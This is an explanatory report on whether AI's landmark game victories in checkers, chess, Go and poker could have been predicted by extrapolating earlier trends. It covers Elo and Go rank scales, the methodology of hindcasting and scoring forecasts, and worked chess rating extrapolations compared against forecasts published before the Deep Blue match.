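# Could the landmark game-playing victories of AI have been predicted by extending the trends visible beforehand?

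## The four victories and how strength is measured in each game

Between 1994 and 2019, computer programs overtook the best human players at checkers, chess, Go and poker. These victories are good test cases for forecasting because each has a date, a human champion to compare against, and a series of weaker programs that came before it. Someone in 1985 or 2010 could have estimated the date by naive extrapolation, which means fitting a simple curve to past performances and extending it to the level of the best human, with no further judgement. How accurate the estimate would have been depends partly on how strength is measured, because each game has its own measure and some are much easier to extrapolate than others.

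### The four events

The first victory came in checkers. In August 1994 the University of Alberta's program Chinook played Marion Tinsley, the dominant player of the previous four decades, in Boston for the man-machine world title. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health, and Chinook took the title without having won a game.

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 in New York. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, with a win counting one point and a draw half a point.

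AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Lee was one of the strongest Go players of his generation.

In January 2017, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and finished ahead by about $1.77 million in chips. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

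### Elo ratings

Chess players carry an Elo rating, a number that rises when they score better than it implied and falls when they score worse. The name comes from Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed the system for the US Chess Federation. Only the gap between two ratings matters. For a player d points above the opponent, the expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

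With a lead of 200 points, the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games, since the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, gives a likely reason for the 400 in the formula: Elo wanted a lead of 200 points, already the width of a "class" of players in the older American system, to mean a 75% score, and 400 comes close enough.

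The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to that table. In the version FIDE (2023) adopted, any lead from 198 to 206 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.76. Real players do slightly worse. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, players with a 200-point lead score under 75% in practice because the ratings themselves are uncertain. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, recalls a similar mismatch with the table in 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014. FIDE compressed its rating scale on 1 March 2024, which is a reason to take earlier ratings from lists published before that date.

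The formula also converts a score into a rating gap. Deep Blue's 3.5 out of 6 is a score of 0.583, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 points. But the match had only six games, and given its wins, draws and losses, the standard error on the score is about 0.15. One standard error either way gives a range from Deep Blue being about 50 points weaker than Kasparov to about 180 points stronger. AI Impacts is a research group that collects evidence on AI progress, and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the related point that winning the match did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. It dates computers passing the best human to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 stood at 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, above Kasparov's best of 2851. The match and the ratings therefore give two defensible dates for the same event, nine years apart.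 A forecaster has to fix the threshold, meaning the level of play that counts as matching the best human, before extending any trend.

### American, international and computer scales

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so its zero point is arbitrary. Adding 300 points to the rating of every player in a pool would leave all expected scores unchanged. The ratings of two pools whose members seldom play each other can therefore drift apart until the same number represents different strengths.

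Top players' American ratings are generally higher than their FIDE ratings. *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025) converts a FIDE rating above 2000 by multiplying it by 1.02 and adding 20, which turns 2800 into 2876. The gap has probably not been constant, since chess players in the 1990s estimated it at anywhere from 50 to 250 points.

Confusing American with international ratings can shift a forecast by more than a year. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by the builders of Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, gives the early history of computer chess in American ratings. It reports that the best program passed 2000 in 1979 and that Deep Thought had reached 2552 by the summer of 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. A forecaster who extended this trend to an international rating of 2800, equivalent to about 2876 in American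 ratings, would predict a date a year and a half too early, even with no other mistakes.

Computer lists are harder to use. Testers rate chess programs (usually called engines) by running thousands of games between them, and as Regan points out, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. The keepers of the Swedish list tried to connect the two by adjusting its ratings by hand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they lowered the whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, when the top ratings had climbed too high compared with humans. Without the second cut, the crossing would be dated earlier than 2006.

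Rating lists also disagree. In the forum post *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman put the difference between two popular lists at perhaps 200 to 250 points for engines as strong as good human amateurs, though the lists roughly agree near 3500. The engine tester Stefan Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, has abandoned the comparison with human ratings. He reports "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixes the rating of the program Stockfish 19 at 3905.

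Checkers has a rating system much like the one in chess. In the mid-1990s the American Checker Federation rated Chinook at 2712 and the best human at 2632, a lead that gives an expected score of about 61% under the formula. Frequent draws make strength harder to measure, because ratings at the top of checkers depend on a few decisive games. Tinsley and Chinook drew 33 of the 39 games in their 1992 match.

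### Go ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go ranks start at around 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu as the player improves. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then count up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. A chart of amateur ranks needs to show lower kyu numbers as stronger and leave no zero between 1 kyu and 1 dan.

Differences in rank can be measured in handicap stones, the extra stones that the weaker player may place on the board before the game starts. One amateur rank is worth about one stone, so a 1 dan amateur would give a 5 kyu player five stones to make the game even. Professional ranks are much closer together, by tradition about three to a stone, so all the professional ranks together span fewer than three stones.

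A program that needs a four-stone handicap to beat a top professional is about four stones short of the threshold, and a forecaster can plot that handicap by year and extend the trend to zero. Plotting ranks is riskier because professional dans are closer together in strength than amateur dans. If the axis spaces them equally, it places the champion several ranks too high and the forecast is too late.

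There is little data on how strong early Go programs were. For that period, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies partly on informed guesses, including some by David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs of the time. Fotland warned that programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, a year after the match with Lee. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. The October version was therefore stronger than any human, unless Ke Jie was more than 360 points better than the program that had just beaten him. This assumes that Elo gaps add up across different opponents, which is only roughly true.

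### Poker win rates

Poker has no rating list to extend. In each hand of Texas hold'em, two players must make bets, called the small blind and the big blind, before they see their cards. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Libratus won 1,766,250 chips over 120,000 hands with a big blind of 100 chips, which is 14.7 chips, or 147 mbb, per hand. A player who folded every hand of two-player poker would alternately lose the small blind (half a big blind) and the big blind, an average loss of 750 mbb per hand. Pluribus won an average of about 48 mbb per hand over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time.

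Luck usually outweighs skill over a small number of hands. If the standard deviation of a single hand's result is ten big blinds, which is plausible when the stacks are deep, the measured win rate has a standard error of 100 mbb after 10,000 hands and about 29 mbb after 120,000. Researchers can reduce this error by correcting for the luck of the cards, but a forecaster can learn little from a record of short matches.

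A win rate measures results against one set of opponents, unlike an Elo rating, which summarises results against a whole pool of players. A win rate of 147 mbb against four particular professionals and one of 100 mbb against somebody else therefore should not be plotted on the same trend line. The alternative is exploitability, which is how much a strategy would lose on average to an opponent who knew it and played the best reply. Researchers can compute or bound it without human players. But nobody can write down a professional's full strategy, so professionals' exploitability is unknown, and there is no human threshold to compare programs against.

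### How a program searches

A chess program starts from the current position and generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on. One move by one player is a ply, and programmers count search depth in plies. At the end of each line, the program scores the position with an evaluation function, which adds up the pieces and adjusts for factors such as pawn structure and control of the centre. It then works backwards, keeping the highest score at its own turns and assuming the lowest at the opponent's, and plays the move with the best resulting score.

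Hsu and colleagues put the typical number of legal moves at 38, so a six-ply tree would contain about three billion positions. With alpha-beta pruning, the program skips a move's remaining replies once it finds one that refutes the move. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about six instead of 38, so six plies need only about 47,000 positions.

More computing power usually means stronger play because it lets a program search deeper and rely less on its crude evaluation of positions. A program that stops after eight plies may count a knight as won when the ninth ply would take it back. By the 1970s programmers had noticed that each added ply was worth roughly 200 rating points. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) puts the gain at close to 100 points for each doubling of speed, but its own figures of 200 points per ply and six times as much computation for each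 added ply work out to about 77. Whether the gain shrinks at greater depths was disputed.

The arithmetic roughly matches the estimated search depth of Deep Blue, the machine that won. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match. Three minutes at that speed is 23 billion positions, enough for about 13 plies if each additional ply takes six times the work. They estimate that in that time Deep Blue searched every line to about 12 plies and spent part of its effort following forcing lines much further.

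The strength gained from extra computing differs in the other games. By the mid-1990s, searching deeper seemed to add little to Chinook's strength at checkers. In Go, a player often has more than 200 legal moves and counting pieces does not show who is ahead, so AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on games, to suggest moves and judge positions. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so the program has to find a strategy that works across all the hands the opponent might have. Extra computing brings that strategy closer to perfect play.

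### Strength against time and against computing power

A forecaster can plot playing strength against either calendar years or computing power. If the best chess program is rated 2400 and the best programs have gained 50 points a year, the line against time reaches a threshold of 2800 in eight years. This forecast uses no knowledge of how the programs work.

On the computing axis, a gain of 400 points is two plies, which takes 36 times the speed. Turning that into a date requires a second forecast, of when somebody will build a machine that fast. If speed doubles every 18 months, a 36-fold gain takes just under eight years and the two methods agree. They give different dates when somebody decides to spend more. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips, and a project willing to pay for that many can gain several years' worth of speed at once. The line against time allows for rising budgets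 only to the extent that budgets were already rising during the period it covers.

Computing power is also hard to measure. IBM's history page *Deep Blue* credits the machine with 200 million positions a second, but its average during the match was 126 million. At 77 rating points per doubling of speed, the difference between these figures is about 50 points, or one year of progress at the pace of the 1980s.

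## How to test a trend forecast using only what was known at the time

A hindcast is a forecast of a past event that uses only information available before a chosen cutoff date. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran more than 6,000 hindcasts on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to milk. Starting from one past year after another, they fitted a trend to the costs of the most recent few years and forecast the cost in every later year in the data. This tests whether a method can predict, whereas a good fit to old data may only mean that the curve was flexible.

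The same procedure works for a game. Take an invented board game whose programs and human players share one rating scale. The champion's rating is 2500, and in 1996 a program beats the champion in a match. A rating list appears every two years:

| Year | 1980 | 1982 | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 | 1990 | 1992 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program | 1500 | 1610 | 1690 | 1810 | 1890 | 2000 | 2100 | 2400 |

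### The event and the cutoff dates

The tester first writes down what counts as the event and what evidence would settle it, precisely enough that two people with the same evidence would name the same year. Old forecasts are often too vague for this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which nobody can score because it is unclear whether a machine that outplays humans at chess would count. For a game, the event could be a match win over the reigning champion or a rating above the best human's, and these can happen years apart, as they did in chess. In the invented game, suppose the rating list first puts a program above the champion in 1998, two years after the match.

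The test needs more than one cutoff date, because accuracy can depend on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant influence on accuracy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found no difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and longer, but that study included only forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The cutoffs should follow a rule that ignores the outcome. In the example, the rule "every list from the third onwards" gives six cutoffs, from 1984 to 1994.

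### Only figures published before the cutoff

A hindcast should use only figures that had been published by the date it forecasts from. If a program earned a rating in 1989 but the first source to give it is a book from 1991, a hindcast from 1990 has to leave it out. When a date is uncertain, the latest possible date should be used. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, for example, dates progress known only to have happened between 2010 and 2015 to 2015.

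Revised figures are harder to notice. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, kept snapshots of American economic statistics as they stood in each quarter from 1965. They then forecast growth in the last quarter of 1975 using the same kind of model and data for the same years, but a different snapshot each time. The forecasts ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%.

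Ratings and benchmarks change in the same way. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2026 it corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less, so the slope of the trend changed as well as its level. A change in level alone also matters if the threshold stays fixed. If the keepers of the invented list later lowered every program by 100 points, as the Swedish keepers did in chess, a hindcast from 1990 on the revised list would give a date two years later than a forecaster in 1990 would have found. Using the list as first printed avoids this error. If only a revised list survives, the tester should say so and work out how far the revision could move the date.

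Hindsight also affects the search for sources. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "jan 6", restricted to results from before 2020, still returned pages about American politics because the search engine used newer knowledge to rank old pages. Compiling old records of game programs involves a similar bias, since histories written after a victory focus on the programs that led up to it.

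Asking a language model for the forecast makes hindsight harder to exclude. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes the latest date from which a forecast may use information from the date the model's training data ends. If a question was settled between the two, the model may recall the answer. All four game victories fall in that gap for any current model, so its opinion about what looked likely in 1985 is poor evidence. A line fitted to dated figures avoids this problem, provided the figures contain no later information.

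### The record, its unit and the threshold

A good unit measures the same thing at the start and end of the record. Farmer and Lafond give electricity as a favourable case, because a kilowatt-hour doesn't change over time, and television sets as a bad one, because the product changes from decade to decade. For game-playing strength, ratings and handicap stones are more consistent units than win rates against changing opponents. A bad unit often produces a kink in the record where the opponents or the test changed.

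The record should also follow one kind of machine. For a match against a world champion, that should be the best machine available at each date, because the challengers will bring the strongest they can build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends only the scores of models that were state of the art at release, which is the right choice for forecasting the frontier. A forecast from typical machines would show when an ordinary computer will match the champion. If typical programs in the invented game are 300 points weaker than the best ones and improve at the same pace, they reach the champion's level six years later.

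Mixing data on typical programs with data on the best programs is a serious mistake, and an easy one to make because early sources often describe commercial machines and later ones describe research projects. Suppose the tester has typical programs up to 1986 and the best programs for 1988 and 1990. The fitted slope rises from 49 points a year to 84, and the forecast from 1990 becomes early 1996. That is almost exactly when the match took place, but the agreement is accidental.

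The threshold has to be on the same scale as the record and set at the level known at the cutoff. Human champions also improve, or retire and leave a weaker successor. If the champion's rating had been rising by five points a year in 1990, the program would have been closing the gap by about 44 points a year instead of 49, and the forecast date would be a little over a year later. Using the champion's actual rating from 1996 would add information that wasn't available in 1990.

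A different threshold can change a trend's slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's fixed 50% success level with the success rate of humans on the same tasks. Measured this way, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period.

### Fitting the line and reading off the date

A least-squares line through the six ratings from 1980 to 1990 rises 49.4 points a year and reaches 2500 early in 2000. More points make the forecast steadier. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as they lengthened the fitting period from four years to sixteen. With only three points, one odd result can move the date by years. Dropping each point in turn and refitting the line shows how far the date shifts.

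Too few data points can also hide a real change. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points to support this. After METR revised its set of tasks in 2026, the post estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend.

A forecast also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law and a curve with a ceiling to METR's record, and finds that the data do little to distinguish them, although their forecasts differ greatly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the same kind of data and predicts a plateau in the near future. By November 2026 no plateau had appeared, and METR was reporting a doubling about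 every 3.6 months.

One reason to prefer a straight line for ratings is that the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, and a forecast should not depend on it. An exponential curve through the invented ratings of 1980 and 1990 reaches 2500 late in 1997, more than two years before the straight line does. Adding 300 points to every rating, including the 2500 target, would change the exponential's date but not the straight line's.

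### Scoring the forecast

The score is the lead-time ratio:

lead-time ratio = (year of event − cutoff year) / (forecast year − cutoff year)

A ratio of 1 is exact. Below 1 the event came sooner than forecast, and above 1 it came later. A ratio from 0.5 to 2 counts as a pass, so a forecast of ten years passes if the event takes between five and twenty. A line that never reaches the threshold, because it is flat or falling, has no ratio and counts as a failure. These are the six hindcasts for the invented game:

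| Cutoff | Points a year | Forecast date | Ratio for the 1996 match | Ratio for the 1998 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 47.5 | 2000.9 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 1986 | 50.5 | 1999.8 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 1988 | 49.0 | 2000.3 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 1990 | 49.4 | 2000.2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 1992 | 49.6 | 2000.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 1994 | 58.1 | 1997.8 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

The 1992 forecast fails when tested against the match date but passes against the rating date, so the event has to be defined first. Against the match date, the 1992 forecast was off by 4.1 years and fails, while the 1984 forecast was off by 4.9 years and passes. This happens because the test divides the error by the forecast's lead time, which allows larger errors in longer-range forecasts, so the error in years is worth reporting too.

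The band from 0.5 to 2 is a convention, and others use different bands. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event fell within 30% of the forecast span, a ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. Only 38 of 80 forecasts made by quantitative trend analysis met that standard. In the invented game, two of the six would meet it for the match and all six for the rating.

A date alone also hides how sure the forecaster was entitled to be. Farmer and Lafond work out a range from the unevenness of past progress. If K is the standard deviation of past gains per step, m the number of gains used and τ the number of steps ahead, the typical error is about

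K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from random ups and downs adding up over time, and the τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true slope. The invented program's five two-yearly gains up to 1990 were 110, 80, 120, 80 and 110, so K is 18.7 points. A forecast ten years ahead covers five steps, so its typical error is 59 points. Allowing for the small sample, a 90% range for the crossing runs from about 1998 to 2003. Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors were about twice what this simple version predicts, because good years tend to follow good years. Correcting for that widens the range to about 1997 to 2005.

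The 1990 forecast passes on its ratio of 0.59, but the 1996 match still falls outside the range, so a forecaster who had published that range would have been surprised.

### Jumps measured in years of progress

The problem in the invented game was the 1994 rating of 2400. AI Impacts measures such events by converting a new result into years of progress at the previous rate, then subtracting the years that actually passed. In its example, a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred or more large. It calls a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure to be meaningful.

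The invented program had been gaining 50 points a year and then gained 300 in two years. It made six years' progress in two, which put it four years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts would not count a four-year jump as substantial. The largest jump on the Swedish rating list in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* is also four years. The size of a jump depends heavily on the earlier pace. If the program had been gaining only ten points a year, the same 300 points would have been a jump of 28 years.

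A jump in the record and a missed forecast date can each occur without the other. Four of the five forecasts made before the jump still pass for the match. For a miss without a jump, imagine a program that starts at 1500, gains 20 points in its first year, 25 in its second, and five more each year after that. After five years its average gain is 30 points a year, and a forecaster using that rate would expect it to need another 28 years to reach 2500. It actually needs 12, a ratio of 0.42, so the forecast clearly fails even though the program never jumps ahead by even one year's progress. Steady acceleration, a moving champion or a badly placed threshold can all make a forecast fail without any jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. That is true, but a tester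 who blames every miss on a breakthrough will overlook these other causes.

### Choosing the record afterwards, and why four successes are not proof

A tester who knows the outcome can usually find a record that would have predicted it. Suppose each of four games offers three plausible records, and each record has an independent 50% chance of passing the test. A method that fixes one record per game in advance passes all four games about 6% of the time. A tester who can pick the best of the three for each game passes all four about 59% of the time. Real records overlap, which makes this advantage smaller but does not remove it. The mixed record above, with its nearly perfect date, is the kind of record that a tester choosing this way would pick.

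Economists have made the mistake of choosing data with hindsight. Stark and Croushore recall a 1991 finding by Diebold and Rudebusch about the index of leading indicators, a set of statistics meant to signal turns in the economy. Its compilers had picked the variables after the fact, and the index gave no useful warning when tested with the data available at the time. A tester can guard against this by fixing a rule for choosing the record before computing any dates, and then reporting the other records too. One such rule is to use the longest published series for the best program, in a unit players use. If nobody was plotting a record at the cutoff, the tester needs a reason for using it that does not depend on the result.

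Even a clean test on four games would be weak evidence, because a method that works only 47% of the time would still get all four right about one time in twenty. Adding more cutoff dates helps less than it seems to, because forecasts made in 1988 and 1990 use mostly the same data and predict the same event. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports the same problem for technology costs, where hindcast errors for a single technology are not independent. The four games are not fully independent either, since faster computers helped in all of them to some degree.

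The larger problem is that these games are on the list because the computers won. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question that someone might have asked in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone given this question in a 2025 test can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A hindcast of a famous victory gives away its answer in a similar way, because we already know the victory happened. If a trend line had reached the champion's level in 2000 but programs were still losing today, the method would have failed, and a list of victories would leave that failure out.

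Careful researchers can also rely on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

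## Extending chess ratings year by year

Chess has the longest rating record of the four games, because programs entered human tournaments in the 1960s and were rated the same way as human players. The four figures below are American ratings from an October 1990 history by Hsu and colleagues.

| Year | Best program | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | MacHack-6 (MIT) | about 1500 |
| 1979 | Chess 4.x (Northwestern University) | 2000 |
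| 1983 | Belle (Bell Laboratories) | 2200 |
| 1990 | Deep Thought (Carnegie Mellon, later IBM) | 2552 |

These figures are uncertain. MacHack-6 was the first program to play as well as an average tournament player, and its 1500 is the rating Hsu and colleagues give for such a player. The figures for 1979 and 1983 mark the years when a program's rating passed a round number, and sources disagree about the dates. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of slides on the history of the field, credits the first master rating (2200) to a different program, Cray Blitz, in 1981.

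Deep Thought's strength is uncertain too. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports a rating above 2650 over 25 consecutive games in 1988, about a hundred points higher than the machine's rating two years later. Regan points out that the US Chess Federation treats a rating from 25 games or fewer as provisional. He also rated the old machines by comparing their moves with those chosen by a much stronger modern program. By that measure, Deep Thought played at 2780, plus or minus 230, in the 1988 Long Beach tournament. From the whole series, he concludes that the early ratings were "basically right".

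### Forecasting from 1990

The threshold also has to be on the American scale. Kasparov's international rating in 1990 was 2800. Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to play at 3400, which they said was 500 points above Kasparov's record, so they must have rated him at about 2900 on the American scale.

A least-squares line through the ratings for 1979, 1983 and 1990, each placed at the middle of its year, rises 50.2 points a year. In mid-1990 the line is at 2552, 348 points below Kasparov. At that rate the gap closes in 6.9 years, which gives a forecast of June 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, so the lead-time ratio (actual over forecast) is 0.99.

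Much of that precision is luck. Using Kasparov's international rating of 2800 by mistake would have given a date of mid-1995, a ratio of 1.4, and people did confuse the two scales. In a Usenet post, *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American*, Alliot (1990) translates a French commentator who compared the machine's projected 3400 with Kasparov's 2800 and calculated that the machine would win at least 23 games out of 25. Mixing the scales made the gap about a hundred points too wide.

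The forecast also depends on the starting year. With MacHack-6 included, the line rises only 43.4 points a year and reaches 2900 in spring 1999, a ratio of 0.78. Under the rule suggested earlier, to use the longest published series for the best program, this is the forecast to score, and the near-perfect one is a variant.

### Forecasting from 1980 and 1986

Forecasts from earlier cutoffs need the champion's rating at the time. The Spectator (1986) gives Anatoly Karpov, champion until 1985, a peak international rating of 2725, which converts to about 2800 on the American scale. Kasparov was rated only slightly higher in 1986, so 2800 works for both cutoffs. A cautious forecaster might have used Bobby Fischer's 1972 international rating of 2785 instead, which makes each predicted date about a year and a half later.

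| Cutoff | Figures fitted | Points a year | Champion (American) | Forecast | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1980 | 1966, 1979 | 38.5 | 2800 | 2000.3 | 0.86 |
| Mid-1986 | 1966, 1979, 1983 | 40.5 | 2800 | 1998.7 | 0.89 |
| Mid-1986 | 1979, 1983 | 50.0 | 2800 | 1995.5 | 1.21 |
| Mid-1990 | 1966, 1979, 1983, 1990 | 43.4 | 2900 | 1999.3 | 0.78 |
| Mid-1990 | 1979, 1983, 1990 | 50.2 | 2900 | 1997.4 | 0.99 |

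All five forecasts pass. The three that use the whole record give dates between late 1998 and early 2000, one to three years too late, because programs gained faster after 1979 than before it. It is a little surprising that the forecast from 1980, made 17 years ahead from two data points, does about as well as the one from 1990.

The forecast from 1980 depends heavily on the guessed rating for MacHack-6. If its true rating was 1400, the forecast date moves to late 1996, and if it was 1600, to 2005. Both dates would still pass, so the result holds even with a fairly large error in the weakest figure.

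Forecasts from short records are much more sensitive to a change in a single date. If the 1986 forecaster accepts 1981 as the year of the first master rating, the line starting in 1979 rises 100 points a year and reaches the champion's rating in 1987, ten years too early. The same change moves the forecast from the line starting in 1966 by about two years.

The end of 1988 is another bad moment to forecast from. A forecaster could reasonably have relied on the recent pace, but a line fitted to the 1979 and 1983 ratings and Deep Thought's 2650 rises 73 points a year and passes the champion in 1992, even with the champion at 2900. The ratio is 2.5, a clear failure. Starting the fit from 1966 gives late 1995 and a ratio of 1.2.

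Part of the yearly gain came from better programming, which is one reason to extend the ratings against time. In Berliner and Hsu (1990), a Usenet exchange, Hans Berliner reports that his machine Hitech rose from a rating of 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 with no increase in hardware speed. That is 53 points a year, about the same pace as the whole record.

### Forecasts published before the match

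David Levy, a Scottish chess master who had won a bet that no program would beat him by 1978, drew a similar line in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). According to a Usenet thread, Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), he extended the trend in programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. He predicted that a program would beat Kasparov in eight years and it took eleven, a ratio of about 1.4. A performance rating measures results over one set of games, so a line through good performances may sit higher than a line through official ratings. This could explain why his date is earlier than the ones in the table. Levy doesn't seem to have trusted the line much, since three years later he guessed 2014.

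L. Stephen Coles made the cleanest of the published extrapolations in *Computer Chess*, a 1994 article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. He projected that the best programs would gain 40 rating points a year and the best humans two, so that programs would catch up in 1997 at a rating of about 2820. But because IBM was planning a machine with a thousand processors, he thought it might happen in 1994 instead. The machine was late, and his original date of 1997 proved correct.

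The exact match with 1997 was partly luck here too. A crossing at a rating of 2820 in 1997 implies that his machine line stood near 2700 in 1994, but Coles rates the best program at the time, Deep Thought II, at just over 2550. Starting from that rating with the same two slopes gives a crossing around the year 2000.

Ray Kurzweil's forecast is harder to pin down because it exists in two versions. Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil* quotes a passage from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) in which Kurzweil expects a computer champion "before the end of the century", and the 1990 book's closing *Chronology* lists "The world chess champion is a computer" under the year 2000. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said he had calculated 1998 and had been "overly conservative by one year".

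Both dates pass, with ratios of about 0.7 for 2000 and 0.9 for 1998. A tester should still score 2000, because that is the date printed in the book's list before the event. Kurzweil's method also differed from Levy's and Coles's. He extrapolated computing speed, estimating how many moves ahead a champion-level machine would have to look and when special-purpose hardware would be fast enough. Hsu and colleagues also reasoned from speed when they wrote that their next machine might win as early as 1992.

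After the match, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of predictions to see which had been nearly right and how far off they were. He compared them with two extrapolations, one based on positions searched per second and the other on rating points gained per year. This was close to the test in this report, but Levy ran it within months after the match, when he already knew the result.

### The Swedish list of commercial programs

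The Swedish list rates commercial programs on standard computers. It is based on thousands of games, so it is statistically a much better record than a few dozen games by a research machine. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, finds that the top program on the list improved fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year. The research machines improved at the same pace, but from a higher level.

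Working back from Rybka's rating of 2902 in 2006 puts the best listed program at roughly 2100 at the end of 1990. At 50 points a year, it would reach Kasparov's 2800 at the end of 2004. A forecaster reading the list in 1990, before the 100-point cut, would have seen about 2200 and predicted the end of 2002. The actual wait until the 1997 match was 0.46 of the first predicted wait and 0.53 of the second, so the first forecast fails and the second passes. They differ only because of the 100-point correction, which was made ten years after the forecast cutoff.

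These dates are rough, because 50 points is the average over 22 years and a forecaster in 1990 had data for only the first few. If the list climbed faster in those early years, the forecast would move closer to the match. The forecast date of 2004 was for the list's own crossing rather than the match. That crossing came in 2006, which gives a ratio of about 1.1, so the method worked well on this record too.

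Anyone forecasting a match with Kasparov should have extended the ratings of the research machines, because his opponent would be the strongest machine available. By 1990, three of Deep Thought's builders were already at IBM designing a machine to challenge him. The Swedish rating list has better statistics, but it covers programs running on ordinary computers.

The list is still useful for checking whether progress was smooth. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in it between 1984 and 2018. The four-year jump mentioned earlier came in 2008, when at least two things changed. The testers moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times the cores, which by Grace's account raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A strong new version of Rybka was also released, and it produced large jumps on other lists that had not changed their hardware.

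Progress also did not slow when programs reached the human level. The top rating on the list was 3558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. A forecaster who worried that programs would level off near the champion's strength would have been wrong, at least for chess.

Deep Blue never played on the Swedish list, so the finding of no large jump does not cover it, but two other comparisons suggest that it was not a leap either. In the research record, the line fitted in 1990 to all four figures reaches 2817 when extended to May 1997, and the line that starts in 1979 reaches 2896. If Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, near 2880 on the American scale, it was a little over one year ahead of the slower line and slightly behind the faster one. Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) plots machine ratings from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, an average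 gain of 46 points a year. Regan observes that Deep Blue falls well below the line through its predecessors on that chart.

### Whether six games settle the event

The ratios above for the research machines all use May 1997 as the date of the event. That date is based on a six-game match against one player, which Deep Blue won by a single point.

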